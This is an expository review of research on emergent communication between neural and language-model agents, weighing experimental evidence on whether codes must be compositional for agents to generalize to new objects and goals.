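LaCroix proposes reflexivity as an alternative target, in which agents that have already learned some signals use them to influence how they learn new ones. For example, two agents with a signal for "yes" could use it to confirm a guess about what a new signal means. Each signal they add makes later ones easier to add, and LaCroix suggests that this feedback between communication and thought could gradually lead to the complexity of natural language.

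The two positions are consistent because the 2019 paper is about how agents could come to have a language, and the 2024 article is about what they can do with one. Someone could believe that only a compositional language can convey complex goals and also that rewarding agents for compositional messages is a bad way to produce such a language. There is still some tension, because in his conclusion to the 2024 article, LaCroix simplifies the key features of language to compositionality, which in 2019 he thought a poor guide for research on how language arose. If reflexive learning produced a flexible code that was not compositional, that would vindicate the earlier paper. If the code could also convey complex goals, it would count against the later one.

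### Three readings of the claim

The claim that agents can pass on goals only in a systematic language could be about goals seen in training, new combinations of familiar parts, or new goals for a partner that did not help invent the code. The warehouse robot with its 100 objects and 100 places can illustrate all three cases.

The claim is false for goals met in training. If a sender and a robot have practised all 10,000 goals, a holistic code is enough, as long as the channel allows 10,000 messages and both agents can remember them. This hardly weakens LaCroix's argument, which is about complex values in complex environments, but it does mean that having many goals is not enough to make language necessary.

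New combinations of familiar parts are harder. Suppose the robot has taken the lamp to many places and many objects to shelf 12, but never the lamp to shelf 12. As with held-out objects, agents with a holistic code cannot work out which message goes with the new goal, so the two agents together must be systematic. But their messages need not contain one symbol for the lamp and another for the shelf, because the agents could share a rule that mixes the two. Only experiments can show whether neural networks learn such rules, and most so far have had agents name objects rather than pursue goals.

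A partner that did not help invent the code has to learn it. This situation is closest to LaCroix's worry about AI systems that have little in common with people. With a compositional code, a new robot could learn every symbol from 100 well-chosen examples, since each example covers one object and one place. With a holistic code, it would need all 10,000. An entangled code would be easy to learn only if the robot could find the rule. The goal may also be of a new kind, such as "keep the lamp away from children". A code for objects and places can't express this, however compositional it is, so the partners would have to extend the code or explain the goal in terms they already share. People do this routinely in natural language, and LaCroix's premises leave open whether agents could do it in another medium.

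## The case that a code can generalize without being compositional

Experiments from 2019 and 2020 suggest that neural networks develop codes that mix the parts of a meaning but can still express new combinations of those parts, at least for naming objects.

An early hint came from *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019). Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to describe two objects at a time, such as a red circle and a blue triangle. The receiver had to name the attributes of both objects and could earn partial credit. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

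Andreas scored each code by how closely a compositional code could imitate it. The imitation gives every attribute value its own table of symbol counts, with one row for each position in the message, and combines two tables $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by the rule

$$\theta * \theta' = A\theta + B\theta'$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ can move symbols to other positions but can't turn them into different symbols. A computer searches for the tables and matrices that produce messages closest to the sender's real ones. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error, which is 0 for a code that follows such a rule exactly and grows as the code departs from one.

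Codes with a lower error lost less reward when the agents moved from familiar pairs to new ones (the correlation between error and loss was 0.50). But they also earned less reward overall, largely because many of them were trivial. A sender that always transmits the same message has a very low error but conveys no information. Both relationships held among the more successful runs too. Andreas also found two codes with quite different errors, 4.30 and 2.96, that earned almost the same reward on new pairs, 0.61 and 0.59. He concluded that a low error is "by no means a necessary condition" for good generalization.

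This is weak evidence, because neither pair of agents had mastered the task. They earned only 0.78 and 0.75 in training, and in both codes some messages stood for more than one object pair. A better test would use agents that solve the training task almost perfectly.

### Larger worlds and better generalization

Chaabouni and colleagues ran that test with their reconstruction game, holding out 10% of the objects and keeping only runs in which the agents had mastered the rest. They tried eleven combinations of attributes and values, giving worlds of 25 to 10,000 objects. For each world they tried channels of many sizes, usually running each setting ten times from different random starting weights.

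The agents' accuracy on new objects depended heavily on the size of the world, with a rank correlation of 0.86. When objects had two attributes with 10 values each, accuracy on new combinations was 0. Smaller networks, which have less room to memorize, did no better. With 100 values per attribute, accuracy was close to perfect. It made no significant difference whether a world was large because it had more attributes or more values.

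In the world with 10 values per attribute, each value appears in training with only about nine values of the other attribute, and the agents can memorize the 90 training objects. In the world with 100 values, each value appears with about 90 others, which is a much stronger clue that objects have separate parts. To test whether this variety matters apart from the number of examples, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds and trained agents on 9,000 from each sample.

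| Values per attribute | Possible objects | Share drawn | Average partners per value in training | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

The agents in the two larger worlds may have done worse partly because no fully compositional code was available to them. Messages had three positions with 100 possible symbols each. If each position encoded only one attribute, one of the two attributes would get a single position, and 100 symbols are too few to distinguish its 140 or 200 values. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust reports that neural networks fail to generalize if those reports are based on experiments with only a few dozen objects.

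The agents also needed more messages than a compositional code requires. Two positions with 100 symbols each give exactly 10,000 messages, enough for a compositional code for 10,000 objects, but no run with that channel succeeded even in training. In worlds of 625 objects or more, the smallest channel that worked had an average of 5.9 messages per object. Baroni (2020), one of the researchers, suggested in *Is compositionality overrated*, a talk on these experiments, that networks need the spare messages to try things out. The agents can then also use those messages for non-compositional codes.

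### Structure and accuracy across many runs

Chaabouni and colleagues compared accuracy on new objects with topsim, posdis and bosdis. They analyzed each of 141 settings separately, because topsim and bosdis tend to fall as the channel gets larger. Only 4 settings showed a significant correlation between accuracy and any of the three measures.

Of the 423 tests (three measures in each of 141 settings), seven passed the experimenters' 1% threshold, not far from the four or so expected by chance. But the tests were weak. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass, so the tests could have missed a moderate link between structure and generalization in every setting.

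The range of scores among successful codes is more informative, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that generalization requires compositionality. Chaabouni and colleagues examined the setting with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three positions with 100 possible symbols. Among codes with more than 98% accuracy on new objects, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64. Some of these codes scored about as low on compositionality as the measures allow.

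In this setting, no highly compositional code had low accuracy. The experimenters also took all successful runs from all settings and, for each measure, selected the codes that scored above 0.5. The share of these codes with more than 80% accuracy on new objects was 0.90 for posdis, 0.50 for bosdis and 0.11 for topsim. A posdis above 0.5 is therefore nearly sufficient for generalization, although it isn't necessary.

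These shares are hard to interpret because they combine results from small and large worlds. Topsim tends to be higher with small channels, which are usable only in small worlds, where agents rarely generalize whatever code they use. This may explain much of topsim's poor result. World size could also have affected the figure for posdis.

### Inside two codes that generalize

Chaabouni and colleagues then analyzed one of the successful codes. It came from the same setting, had a posdis of 0.70 and gave more than 99% accuracy on new objects. They first measured how much information each position carried about each attribute. In the table's units, a position with a score of 4.61 for an attribute would be enough to identify which of 100 values the attribute had with certainty.

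| Position | Information about attribute 1 | Information about attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.16 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 0.13 |

Position 3 mostly carries attribute 1, and position 2 mostly carries attribute 2. Position 1 carries a little information about both, which lowers the code's posdis because it contributes only about 0.2 to the average, while each of the other two contributes about 0.9.

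Position 1 might have been noise that the receiver had learned to ignore. To test this, the experimenters took messages that the receiver had read correctly and shuffled the symbols in one position across all of them, so that each message had two of its own symbols and one from another message. They also shuffled two positions at once, which left each message with only one of its own symbols. They repeated both tests on a second code, which was equally accurate on new objects but had a posdis of just 0.05. The table gives the percentage of values that the receivers still got right.

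| Positions left intact | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 only | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

In the first code, the receiver gets attribute 1 right 89% of the time from position 3 alone, and attribute 2 right 68% of the time from position 2 alone. Position 1 is nearly useless by itself, but adding it to position 3 raises accuracy on attribute 1 to 100%, and adding it to position 2 does the same for attribute 2. So the receiver uses position 1 to resolve what the other two positions leave ambiguous.

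The symbols in positions 2 and 3 don't fully identify the attribute values because some values share a symbol. The sender used 96 symbols in position 2 and 98 in position 3, although each attribute has 100 values. That shortage alone would lower accuracy by only a few percentage points, so the sender must have reused symbols for many values when it didn't have to. In an example Baroni gave, one symbol means either value 53 or value 72, and another symbol determines which. The symbol in position 1 was a better guide than usual to attribute 2 when the symbol in position 2 was a poor one, and to attribute 1 when the symbol in position 3 was a poor one.

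This makes the code partly entangled. Suppose the sender has to describe a new object with value 72 on the first attribute, and its value on the second attribute also shares a symbol with another value. The sender then needs a symbol in position 1 that rules out both 53 and that other value. The right choice depends on both attributes, so no list of separate meanings for the symbols in position 1 would be complete.

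Chaabouni and colleagues point out that human languages also contain ambiguous words, which listeners interpret from context. Baroni, who spent about a week analysing such codes, thought the resemblance was slight and called the networks' kind of ambiguity "bizarre". He suspected that it arises because training improves a network in many small steps and never removes its early, partial solutions, so traces of them remain in the finished code. He presented this as an intuition and has no mathematical account of it.

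The code with a posdis of 0.70 is still mostly compositional, so it shows only that some entanglement does no harm. The second code is stronger evidence. None of its positions specializes in an attribute, and shuffling any one of them leaves at most 8% of objects fully correct. Rearranging the symbols within each message brings that figure to 0, so their order also matters. Yet the agents used this code correctly for more than 99% of unseen objects. A lookup table could not do this, so the code must follow some regularity, but Chaabouni and colleagues could not work out what it is.

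### Contrary results with less training data

Some later experiments did find a link between compositionality and generalization. Rita and colleagues, including Emmanuel Dupoux, who had also worked on the 2020 experiments, used objects with six attributes of 10 values each. The agents trained on only 4,000 of the million possible objects. Rita and colleagues argued that in ordinary training the receiver fits too closely to the sender's messages about the training objects, and that this harms the code the sender develops.

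To control the receiver's fit, Rita and colleagues introduced a new receiver after every update to the sender and trained it for a fixed number of steps. With fewer than about 50 steps the receiver learned too little, and with more than about 250 it overfitted. With the best number of steps, accuracy on the attributes of new objects was 0.95, compared with 0.58 under ordinary training, and topsim was 0.42, compared with 0.22. As the number of steps changed, topsim and accuracy rose and fell together. They suggest that this link did not appear in the 2020 experiments because ordinary training produces too narrow a range of codes.

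Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, found a similar link without changing the training method. They trained 30 pairs of agents on about 5,300 of a million objects. The correlation with accuracy on new objects was about 0.8 for topsim and 0.74 for bosdis, but only 0.29 for posdis, which was not significant. In the 2020 experiments, posdis had been the best predictor and topsim the worst.

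The amount of training data is a likelier explanation for the 2020 result than a narrow range of codes, since topsim ran from 0.11 to 0.64 in the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues studied most closely. Their agents saw 90% of all objects, and many codes reached 98% accuracy, which left little variation for structure to explain. The agents in the later experiments saw less than 1% of objects, and with so few examples, accuracy varies a lot from code to code.

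The studies also measured generalization differently. Rita and colleagues tested a newly trained receiver, and Chaabouni and colleagues had found that compositional codes help new receivers. But this difference can't explain Cheng and colleagues' result, because they tested the original partners.

None of this makes full compositionality necessary. Rita and colleagues' best codes reached 95% accuracy with a topsim of about 0.4, well below 1. They also found no link between topsim and generalization when the agents described photographs. *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023) reports no simple correlation between compositionality and systematicity in games with images. Most plausibly, more structure helps when agents have few examples of simple objects, but they can generalize without much of it when examples are plentiful.

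### Codes that suit the task

In all these experiments the agents invented the codes, so the experimenters couldn't choose which kinds to compare. Kharitonov and Baroni instead wrote the codes by hand and trained only the receiver. They compared a compositional code with their difference-and-sum code. The objects had two attributes with 31 values each, and the receiver trained on four-fifths of the 961 objects.

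They then varied what the receiver had to do with a message. In one task it had to report the object's two original values, and in another their difference and sum. In a third task it had to report two other mixtures of the values, which matched neither code.

In the small example with three values per attribute, the task determines which code is easier for the receiver to use. For the object (1, 2), the compositional message is 12 and the entangled message is 20. If the task is to report the original values, 1 and 2, a receiver of the compositional code only has to copy the message. If the task is to report the difference and the sum, 2 and 0, a receiver of the entangled code can copy the message, but a receiver of the compositional code has to calculate the answer.

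| Task | Compositional code: accuracy on new objects | Passes through the data to learn | Entangled code: accuracy on new objects | Passes through the data to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the original values | 0.97 | 5.3 | 0.08 | 20.1 |
| Report the difference and the sum | 0.06 | 20.1 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| Report two other mixtures | 0.00 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 26.6 |

Each accuracy is an average over 20 runs with one type of network. A second type gave nearly the same accuracies, with 0.10 in place of 0.08. The receivers always learned the training objects perfectly, so the low accuracies reflect a failure to generalize.

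Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional code has no advantage independent of the task. The results support this, but they also suggest that the choice of rule matters. When the receiver had to recover the original values, as a robot must recover the object and the place from an order, the entangled code failed on more than 90% of new objects. Two short formulas would have solved every case, but the networks didn't find them. An entangled code is useful only if the receiver learns its rule easily.

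### Why rotation does no harm

A second experiment by Kharitonov and Baroni used an entangled code with a rule that networks do learn easily. The sender described a point inside a circle of radius 1. In the compositional code, one symbol gave the horizontal coordinate $x$ and the other gave the vertical coordinate $y$, each rounded to one of 100 steps. In the rotated code, the sender turned the axes by 45 degrees and sent the point's coordinates $u$ and $v$ on the new axes. Each symbol carried equal information about $x$ and $y$, and the receiver needed both symbols to recover either one.

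The receiver had to give the original coordinates in both cases. It learned the two codes at almost the same speed and had almost the same error on new points. The algebra explains why:

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad v = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad y = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The last layer of a typical network computes weighted sums. It can recover $x$ from the compositional code with weights of 1 and 0 on the first and second symbols' numbers, and from the rotated code with weights of about 0.71 and −0.71. Because the network starts with random weights, neither pair should be harder to learn, and the same is true for any angle of rotation. The receiver also has to learn which number each symbol stands for, but this is equally hard in both codes.

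The difference-and-sum code allows no such shortcut, because it transmits remainders, which wrap around, and simple weighted sums can't undo the wrapping. The receiver also had to choose among 31 separate categories, whereas in the circle task it had to produce a number.

Some goals are more like the points in the circle. For example, a person could direct a robot to a spot on a warehouse floor by its distances along two diagonals instead of two walls. If this result carries over, a neural network would learn to follow such instructions just as easily, although neither number would measure distance in a direction people normally use.

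### Whether researchers should aim for compositionality

Based on these experiments, Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as an end goal and aim directly at what they want from a code, such as fast learning, easy transmission and good generalization. They write that the present emphasis on compositionality might be "a misguided effect of our human-centric bias".

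In his talk, Baroni added that human language is less compositional than people assume. When he searched the web for "blue banana", the first result was a densely populated region of Europe. Roger Levy objected from the audience that the region has this name because of what "blue" and "banana" ordinarily mean, so the name builds on compositionality. Baroni largely agreed and offered a better example. English speakers could call bananas "yellow, curved, tube-shaped fruits", which would be more compositional, but a single word is handier for something they eat all the time. He would like neural networks to have a similar mixture of compositional and non-compositional expressions.

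Another listener, Josh Tenenbaum, pointed out that people can learn a word from one example and work out what a speaker probably means. Compositionality might be much more valuable to learners with those abilities than to networks that improve by small adjustments. Baroni thought this was worth testing but worried that such learners would have compositionality built in. Tenenbaum's objection seems right, within limits, because all the experiments described here used one broad kind of learner.

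Even Baroni accepts that compositional codes have other advantages. People can read them more easily, which would help anyone checking what machines tell each other. Chaabouni and colleagues also conclude that encouraging compositionality would make codes easier to spread among many agents. That conclusion is in tension with the advice to forget about compositionality, which two of the same researchers gave in the same year.

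Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that nothing is special about a compositional code apart from the task. An experimenter can scramble the objects in any way, make the scrambled version the right answer, and use the same scrambling as the code. The receiver does well because it only has to copy the message.

They reply that real-world tasks are not arbitrary. The same underlying factors turn up in many situations and matter for many tasks. For instance, we can expect many languages to have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing", because the first is more useful.

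This is a good reply for goals like those of the warehouse robot. The robot may have to fetch a lamp one day, check whether the lamp is fragile the next, and clear shelf 12 the day after. Each task involves the object or the place, and none involves their sum. With a compositional code, the robot can use the same symbol for the lamp in every task involving it. Kharitonov and Baroni's own results also support this reply, since the code that matched the task did best each time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which tasks are typical, and on that question Auersperger and Pecina appeal to what it is reasonable to expect.

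The reply makes compositional codes a sensible default for agents that share many tasks, but it doesn't make them necessary. Even a factor that recurs constantly can be recovered from a code that mixes it with others. Position matters in almost everything a robot does, and the receivers in the circle experiment recovered it equally well from rotated coordinates. Auersperger and Pecina separately object that the randomly chosen held-out objects in the 2020 experiments are too easy a test, and they ran their own experiments with a harder one.

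## Whether agents develop language-like codes without being pushed to

Even if compositional codes suit agents that share many tasks, agents may not develop them unprompted. In 2016 and 2017, several teams reported that neural networks trained only to succeed at a task had invented codes people could interpret. But Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argued in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that such codes appear only when experimenters heavily restrict how the agents can communicate.

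### The Task and Talk game

Their game, Task and Talk, has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, can't see the object but must name two of its attributes in a given order, such as shape and then colour. There are six such tasks, and only the questioner knows which one applies.

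The game has two rounds. In each, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. After the second round, the questioner names the two values. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise, and they learn by REINFORCE. Kottur and colleagues divided the knowledge this way so that the agents would need a dialogue. If the answerer knew the task, it could just send the two values, and the questioner would never have to speak.

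The agents trained on 80% of the objects, and the experimenters tested them on the rest. In each of three settings the agents learned the training objects perfectly, but with very different codes.

In the first setting, each agent had 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a holistic code, in which its two replies together named the whole object. Some objects had several names. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The questioner identified the object from its name and reported the two values it needed. Two replies from 64 symbols make 4,096 possible names, so the agents had no reason to limit how many they used.

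In the second setting, the questioner had three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answerer had twelve, one for each value. An obvious compositional code was available, but the agents found another. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it wanted: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. It didn't need to convey their order because it could put the values in order itself at the end. The answerer then had 144 two-symbol sequences with which to identify one of 16 pairs of values. Its second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol meant different things in different tasks.

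In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so it had to treat each question separately. The questioner now used Y to ask for the shape, X for the colour and Z for the style. For a red filled square, it could ask Y and get 2, meaning square, then ask X and get 4, meaning red. The meaning of a reply still depended on the question, since four symbols had to cover twelve values. The symbol 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, but a question and its reply together always stood for one attribute of the object.

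| Symbols for questioner | Symbols for answerer | Answerer remembers first round | New objects: both values right | New objects: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

The test had only 78 questions, six for each of about 13 objects (a fifth of the 64), so the three scores for getting both values right amount to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. In the third setting, most errors came from the answerer giving a wrong value of the right attribute, such as the wrong colour.

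Memorizing alone could explain the first score. If the answerer treats a new object as a familiar one that differs from it in a single attribute, the questioner will get both values right in the one-third of tasks that don't involve that attribute, and at least one value right in every task. That would give 26 correct answers, more than the agents got in the first setting and only four fewer than in the second.

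### How far the restrictions determined the code

The restrictions in the third setting left a compositional code as the only perfect solution, provided that the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task, as it did in this experiment. Two replies, each chosen from four symbols, make 16 sequences, exactly as many as there are pairs of values, so the replies cannot also carry information about the third attribute.

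With only three question symbols, the task about colour and shape has to share a question with the task about colour and style. The reply to that question can't depend on style, because the first task needs all its replies for colour and shape, or on shape, because the second needs all its replies for colour and style. It can therefore depend only on colour, and the same reasoning applies to the other two questions.

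Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. The arithmetic suggests that both were necessary. An answerer with a memory and four symbols could still have matched the 16 sequences to the 16 pairs of values arbitrarily.

Chaabouni and colleagues found that their own agents generalized well once the world was large enough. They listed this experiment among those that researchers should repeat with larger and more varied inputs before concluding that agents need special designs or training methods. An agent with about 51 training objects can easily memorize them all.

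This objection is right about generalization, but it does not refute the claim in the 2017 paper's title, because even the most compositional codes in the large worlds scored far below the maximum on every measure.

Kottur and colleagues blame the poor score in the second setting on the code not being compositional, but the agents probably failed because the answerer never learned to ignore the attribute the task didn't ask about. Each task asked about two of an object's three attributes, and the test objects, such as a red dotted square, were new only as combinations of all three. The training objects almost always included some other red square. If the answerer had learned to ignore style when the task was colour and shape, an arbitrary name for "red square" would have been enough.

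### Limits on the channel and on the network

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, suggested that experimenters had paid too much attention to the channel and too little to the size of the networks. They illustrated the trade-off between message length and memory with five shapes and five colours. If agents number the 25 combinations arbitrarily, a message needs only 5 binary symbols, because 2⁵ is 32. If they describe shape and colour separately, it needs 6, 3 for each. But the arbitrary numbering needs 25 entries in memory, while the compositional code needs only 10. Agents should therefore favour a compositional code when they have little memory and a holistic one, such as the arbitrary numbering, when the channel is narrow.

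They tested this with a million objects, each with six attributes of ten values. Giving each object its own message takes at least 20 binary symbols. A code with separate symbols for each attribute needs 4 per attribute, or 24 in total. They tried messages of 19 to 25 symbols and networks with about 72,000 to 1.5 million adjustable weights, and trained each combination ten times. They expected networks below some size to fail, networks above some larger size to memorize, and only those in between to develop compositional codes.

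Resnick and colleagues found the lower limit but not the upper one. With 24 symbols, all but the smallest networks could learn the task with a perfectly compositional code. Larger networks could also learn it with fewer symbols, which requires a code that mixes attributes. Large networks sometimes memorized the training objects, and one with 971,400 weights was right about all of them and wrong about every new object. But memorizing was the exception, even among the largest networks. The researchers suggest that training on so many examples almost forces a network to generalize, or that their kind of network is somewhat biased towards compositional codes.

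This is the best evidence that compositional codes can arise without a restriction designed to rule out the alternatives. But the networks had several advantages. They received each object as a list of attributes and were trained with Gumbel-softmax, which passes the receiver's error back to the sender. The channel was also wide enough for a compositional code.

A tight channel can push agents towards a compositional code or away from one, depending on how closely the number of available symbol sequences matches the number of attribute values. In Task and Talk, the four reply symbols exactly match the four values of each attribute, so a channel with no spare messages leaves room only for the compositional code. With ten values per attribute and binary symbols, a compositional code leaves six of each attribute's 16 sequences unused, so a channel with no spare messages rules it out. Chaabouni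 and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the old idea that scarce messages encourage structure. Their agents needed spare messages and generalized no worse with even wider channels.

### What the agents perceive and what the game requires

In all of these experiments the agents received objects as lists of attributes, so the experimenters had already divided the world into parts for them. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* reports one study that also used such lists and another in which agents had to find the parts themselves in raw images. The lists in the first study described 463 familiar things, such as cats and sofas, by features such as having a tail or being black. Topsim ranged from 0.13 with messages of at most two symbols to 0.26 with messages of up to ten. In the second study, the images showed coloured shapes on a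 floor, and topsim ranged from 0.006 to 0.13. The experimenters concluded that structured codes are most likely when agents perceive the world as structured.

The two studies also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. The highest-scoring image game had 20 candidates in each round and matched the lowest score for feature lists. The other image games had only two candidates and scored lower. Untrained networks also produced somewhat similar messages for similar feature lists, so some of the structure comes from how networks process their input rather than from learning to communicate.

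The number of candidates may matter as much as the form of the input. With 20 candidates, the agents used 1,068 different messages, which began with the object's horizontal position and ended with its vertical position. In one of the two-candidate games, the object appeared in different places to the two agents, so they could not use its position to identify it. The objects came in five colours and five shapes, in equal numbers, and the agents used only five messages, one for each colour.

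The agents never mentioned shape because colour alone was enough to win most rounds. The two candidates have different colours in 80% of rounds, and in the other 20% a guess is right half the time, so an agent that knows only the colour is right in 80% + 10% = 90% of rounds. The agents scored 90.4% in training and 89.9% on new images. A word for shape could have raised their success by at most ten percentage points, and they would have had to learn to recognize shapes first.

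Lazaridou and Baroni describe an even starker case, in which Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents to tell photographs of everyday objects apart and then tested them on patches of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols can't have meant "dog" or "car". Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that agents develop a code good enough for the task, and that it is "wishful thinking" to hope for more.

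### Several senders for one object

Some recent methods produce compositional codes much more reliably. In the main experiment of *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, videos show two balls each sliding down a ramp and bouncing. A receiver has to judge which ball is more elastic and which has more friction, using only messages from senders that watched the videos. Each property has five levels, and each sender's message has two positions with five possible symbols, so one position is enough to encode each property.

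With one sender per ball (the two-agent condition), 43 of 80 runs (54%) produced a compositional code, defined as a positional disentanglement (posdis) score above 0.4. With four senders per ball, each of which saw only two of the eight video frames, all 80 runs did, and accuracy on new combinations of elasticity and friction rose from 77% to 98%. With three senders per ball, all 20 runs produced a compositional code.

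The proposed explanation is that the receiver has to combine messages from senders that each saw only part of the evidence, which favours messages that are easy to interpret separately. The result does not seem to depend on senders having different events to report, such as the slide and the bounce, because it was the same when each sender got randomly chosen frames. It also seems unlikely that four senders do better simply because they can transmit more, since giving a single sender per ball four symbols instead of two lowered the share of compositional codes, to 7 of 20 runs. The study describes this control as having matched bandwidth, but four senders with two symbols each transmit eight symbols, while the single sender transmits four.

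The four-sender codes had an average posdis of 0.999, but the agents' accuracy on new combinations is stronger evidence of compositionality. This version of posdis divides by the information a position carries about its main property, not by the position's entropy. A position that carries almost no information can therefore score close to 1 if that information concerns only one property.

The setup also added pressures besides the extra senders. Every message had ready-made positions, and the experimenter trained three receivers at once and repeatedly reset them, so the code had to be easy to relearn. With one sender per ball and no resets, only 20% of runs were compositional.

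### Learning the parts first

*CtD* ("Composition through Decomposition") trains agents to learn basic concepts before combining them. First, the sender gets several pictures that share exactly one feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal representations of them and replaces the result with the nearest entries in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that serve as words. Then the agents use the same codebook to communicate about several features at once, such as "blue" and "triangle".

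The first step greatly improved accuracy on new combinations. On synthetic objects with five attributes, agents reached an accuracy of 1.00 with the first step and 0.25 without it. On images of coloured shapes, they reached 0.99 and 0.26. For the synthetic objects, agents that had taken the first step needed no training in the second. The method depends on showing the sender several pictures at a time in the first step, because almost all of the structure disappeared when the sender saw only one.

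Learning simple cases first doesn't always have this effect. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a sender saw examples of a rule that transforms a coloured grid, and a receiver had to apply the rule to a new grid. Some agents learned single operations first, then pairs, then sequences of three. They solved 15.8% of new three-step rules, while agents that trained on everything at once solved 2.3%. The 15.8% was close to the 19.2% that agents achieved when they could exchange continuous numbers instead of symbols.

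The code nevertheless showed almost no compositional structure. Its posdis was near zero, and the message for a pair of operations contained the name of either one in only 4% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. Training on simple cases first helped instead by keeping agents out of the bad equilibrium of Lewis's game, in which the sender transmits nearly the same message whatever it sees. Agents that trained on everything at once tended to fall into this equilibrium. When there are only a few dozen single operations to learn, a constant message does noticeably worse than an informative one, so the agents avoid it. Capone got almost the same benefit without any stages, reaching 15.0% accuracy, by rewarding the sender for messages that depended on what it saw.

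The two methods probably affect structure differently because *CtD* constrains the code much more tightly. It provides exactly as many words as there are basic concepts, and makes each message as long as the list of features it conveys. Capone's agents had 32 symbols and eight positions for 30 operations, and nothing in their training required them to reuse a name.

### Language models with different memories

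A language model's weights don't change during a game, so what it learns has to be stored in text. Talebirad and colleagues varied how this was done. In addition to the shared public table, they gave some agents a private notebook of up to 150 words, which each agent could rewrite after every round. Other agents could see only their last 20 rounds.

With 25 possible messages for eight objects, pairs with notebooks were right 87% of the time and pairs without them 75%. But the average topsim was 0.10 with notebooks and 0.38 without. This fits Task and Talk, where the answerer without a memory used the more structured code. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only three runs of each kind, the scores varied widely, and the pairs without notebooks more often used one message for several objects.

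A channel with exactly eight messages mainly made coordination unreliable and did not encourage structure. Both kinds of pairs averaged 54%. If two objects get the same message early on, the agents have no spare messages to fix the mistake with. Some runs avoided the problem or recovered from it and did well, while others stayed at a low level.

The clearest compositional code came from a sender that assigned A to red, B to small, C to blue, D to circle and E to square in its notebook. It planned to send colour and shape, and to mention size only when necessary. Its partner kept a list of whole messages, yet the pair was right 88% of the time.

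Two different language models can also develop a shared compositional code for a much larger world. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) used models from different providers and had a separate optimizer rewrite each model's instructions based on its results. Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and each message had twelve binary symbols. There were 4,096 objects and 4,096 possible messages, so a code that distinguished every object had to use every message. The models developed a code with three symbols for each letter, and it worked for new objects.

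The same system performed near chance when messages were too short to give each letter its own block of symbols. Each object had three letters from an alphabet of six, so separate blocks would take nine binary symbols, but messages had only eight. A code can still succeed by treating the object as a three-digit number in base six and sending that number in binary. This code is entangled, meaning that its symbols don't divide up by letter. The models succeeded only after the experimenters penalized the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimized the sender first, and even then only in some runs.

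Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so these results don't show what agents would invent from scratch. But that training doesn't guarantee a compositional code, since Talebirad and colleagues' agents usually ended up with lookup tables.

### How rare language-like codes are

By default, agents still rarely invent language-like codes, with Resnick and colleagues' networks as the main exception. But an experimenter who knows the attributes in advance and designs the channel and the training around them can now get a compositional code almost every time.

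The methods work less well when a world has no such obvious parts. In another game from the multi-sender study, agents had to identify categories of photographs. They memorized a code for each category and scored 27.5% on new categories, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple comparison of the same visual features, without any messages, scored 50%. *CtD* reports lower compositionality on photographs of everyday scenes than on synthetic images.

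*CtD* also tests agents on QR codes that each encode five attributes, with no visible part corresponding to any one attribute. Agents that skipped the first step, learning basic concepts, reached an accuracy of 0.98 with an almost completely non-compositional code. Agents that learned the concepts first reached only 0.95. The right pressure therefore depends on the world the agents describe, and no experimenter has found one that works everywhere.

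The codes in these experiments are also language-like only in a limited sense. None has anything like a verb that takes a subject and an object, so even the most successful methods produce something closer to a list of adjectives than to a human language.

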